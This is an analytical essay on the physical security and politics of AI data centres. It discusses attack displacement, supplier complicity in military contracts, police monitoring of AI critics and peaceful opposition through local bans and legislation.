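Guards and fences at one site can shift attacks to another, where they may do more damage. Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance of an attack on a data centre from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and each attack would cost the owner £10 million. The owner's expected loss falls by £600,000 a year. But if two-thirds of the deterred attacks move to a power line serving homes, the yearly chance of an attack there rises by 4 percentage points. If each of those attacks costs the public £50 million, the public's expected loss rises by £2 million a year. The total expected loss therefore rises by £1.4 million a year, even though there are fewer attacks.

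Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often attackers of AI suppliers switch targets. But because attackers might switch, governments and suppliers have reason to plan protection for a whole area, including its utilities and small contractors, and to spend part of the money on repairs. Lubrano similarly recommends both more redundancy and better site security.

In the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 per cent of surveyed professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. The survey measured concern, not the number of attacks. American proposals differ over who should be responsible for protecting them. A Michigan bill would require some data centres to plan for incidents and disasters, and would fine those that didn't comply (MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5849* (2026)).

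US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, some of whose constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, wants a national strategy to protect such neighbours, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* reported that another federal bill could let owners of critical infrastructure use anti-drone weapons. A company that brought down a drone over a residential street to protect its servers would put the people living there at some risk.

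Insurance can cover financial losses but can't restore a customer's lost data, and ordinary property policies usually exclude war. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that customers in the Gulf may reasonably ask for assurance that the disruption of March 2026 won't happen again, and that no cloud company there can give it. A government can insure a company that private insurers refuse to cover, as Britain did for Huntingdon. This keeps a legal business open, but taxpayers bear a risk that the company's customers might otherwise have paid for.

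When an army shares a data centre with civilians, the civilians bear part of the army's risk without compensation. Moving the military work to a separate building would protect them, and the defence ministry should pay for the move because its work creates the danger. But the army would lose the savings from sharing, and an enemy could more easily show that the new building was a military objective.

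### How can a supplier answer the accusation?

Whether a supplier is complicit is a separate question from how secure it is. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should look for harms linked to their products and use their influence to prevent them. If that fails, they should consider ending the business relationship.

A cloud company can ask a military customer what it wants the computing for, and keep the right to suspend the service. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right in the Nimbus contract. A chip maker has to do most of its checking before a sale. The operator of a shared grid can do very little, and should explain why instead of promising to supervise its customers' computers.

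Published terms let employees and outsiders show that a customer has broken them, as happened before Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit. They would be more useful if companies also reported how many customers they had investigated and suspended. These measures cost money, and some customers will leave because they don't want a supplier asking questions. A company that investigates may also find it harder to claim ignorance later, which gives it a reason not to look.

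Employees may be the first to notice misuse, but they can also damage equipment or steal data. The American Security Project lists insiders among the physical threats to AI infrastructure. A company can limit who has access to its machines and still protect staff who complain. If managers treat every objector as a possible saboteur, employees will have more reason to keep quiet or go straight to the press.

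The Counter Extremism Project adds that governments and companies should make clear who is responsible for harmful AI decisions. This would help most where that person can correct mistakes.

### Do concessions reward violence?

If a company drops a customer after an arson attack, other groups may conclude that arson works. SHAC's campaign supports this worry, because each company's departure made the next threat more credible. The judges in *Fullmer* found that protests against a company stopped as soon as SHAC's leaders had written confirmation that it had cut ties with Huntingdon, and that the defendants used these successes as an example to the next companies.

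But a company that refuses to change anything after an attack is also letting the attackers influence its policy. Suppose it finds that a customer is using its software for illegal surveillance, and then somebody burns one of its vans. If it kept the contract to avoid looking weak, the surveillance would continue to harm its victims.

A better test is whether the company would have made the same decision, on the same evidence, if nobody had attacked it. A company can more credibly say yes if it sets its rules in advance, publishes its reasons and refuses to bargain with anonymous groups. Attackers may still take the credit, as Palestine Action did when Elbit sold its Oldham business. The test is also too strict for small suppliers. A minicab company may reasonably give up a contract because its drivers are being threatened at home, and a government that wants the company to stay has to protect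 the drivers.

### What evidence did the police cite?

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an information-sharing unit inside the Philadelphia police, warned other agencies that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) revealed the confidential bulletin in June 2026. The unit's analysts acknowledged having no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area.

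They relied on news reports and social media posts, including one user's wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to a movement against robots in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The bulletin also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer who had represented a defendant in *Fullmer*, objected to associating AI sceptics with terrorists.

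Pennsylvania's authorities had been criticised for this kind of monitoring before. In 2010 the governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

The analysts were right that anger about data centres could lead to violence. Four months after their warning, someone fired into Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) drew on a survey of online posts and found that a small but growing number of comments were violent. It also cited a count of hundreds of local opposition groups across 42 states by the end of 2025.

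Police can learn very little about who is dangerous from who protests, because so many opponents are peaceful. Suppose 50,000 people in a region campaign or post angrily about data centres, and five of them are planning violence. Even a screening method that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would flag about 505 people, about 500 of them harmless. The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking for a specific target, the ability to attack it and steps towards doing so. These signs are relevant even if the suspect has never been to a protest.

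Lubrano sees a similar problem in the US government's new counter-terrorism strategy, which makes far-left terrorism one of its top priorities. Anarchists have carried out many attacks on technology, but so have far-right extremists and people with no clear ideology. Investigators who look mainly at the left could miss these other attackers while watching many people who have done nothing wrong.

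### Are the peaceful routes closed?

The Counter Extremism Project warns that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may convince people that peaceful protest is useless and push a few towards violence. Americans who object to a data centre near their homes often do have a peaceful way to stop it.

Data centres became a significant issue in races and ballot measures across the country during the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Residents objected to possible effects on electricity bills, water use and noise, while supporters pointed to jobs, investment and tax revenue.

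Opponents had won many local decisions before the elections. By August more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, and New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium on the largest ones, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The law firm cited an estimate that local action had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. It also reported that 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a measure against data centres.

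On 19 November the US Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that supporters say would make data centres pay more of the cost of connecting them to the grid. According to Edwards, the office of one of the bill's sponsors estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy. The vote didn't make the bill law, but the bill addresses one of the most common complaints about data centres.

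These successes may not be repeated everywhere, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong and well organised. A developer may also sue a town that turns it down. *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (Axios, 2026) describes a bill that would make such lawsuits harder. But *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported in March on another bill, which would limit federal lawsuits against data-centre permits and so take away one of the opponents' peaceful options.

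Local bans also do little about complicity, because a company that loses a local vote can build in another state and keep its military contracts. Opponents of a distant war have to use other methods, such as shareholder motions, lawsuits, journalism and pressure on the officials who license exports. These have sometimes worked, as with Microsoft's partial withdrawal and Britain's suspension of some arms licences, but only after months of campaigning.
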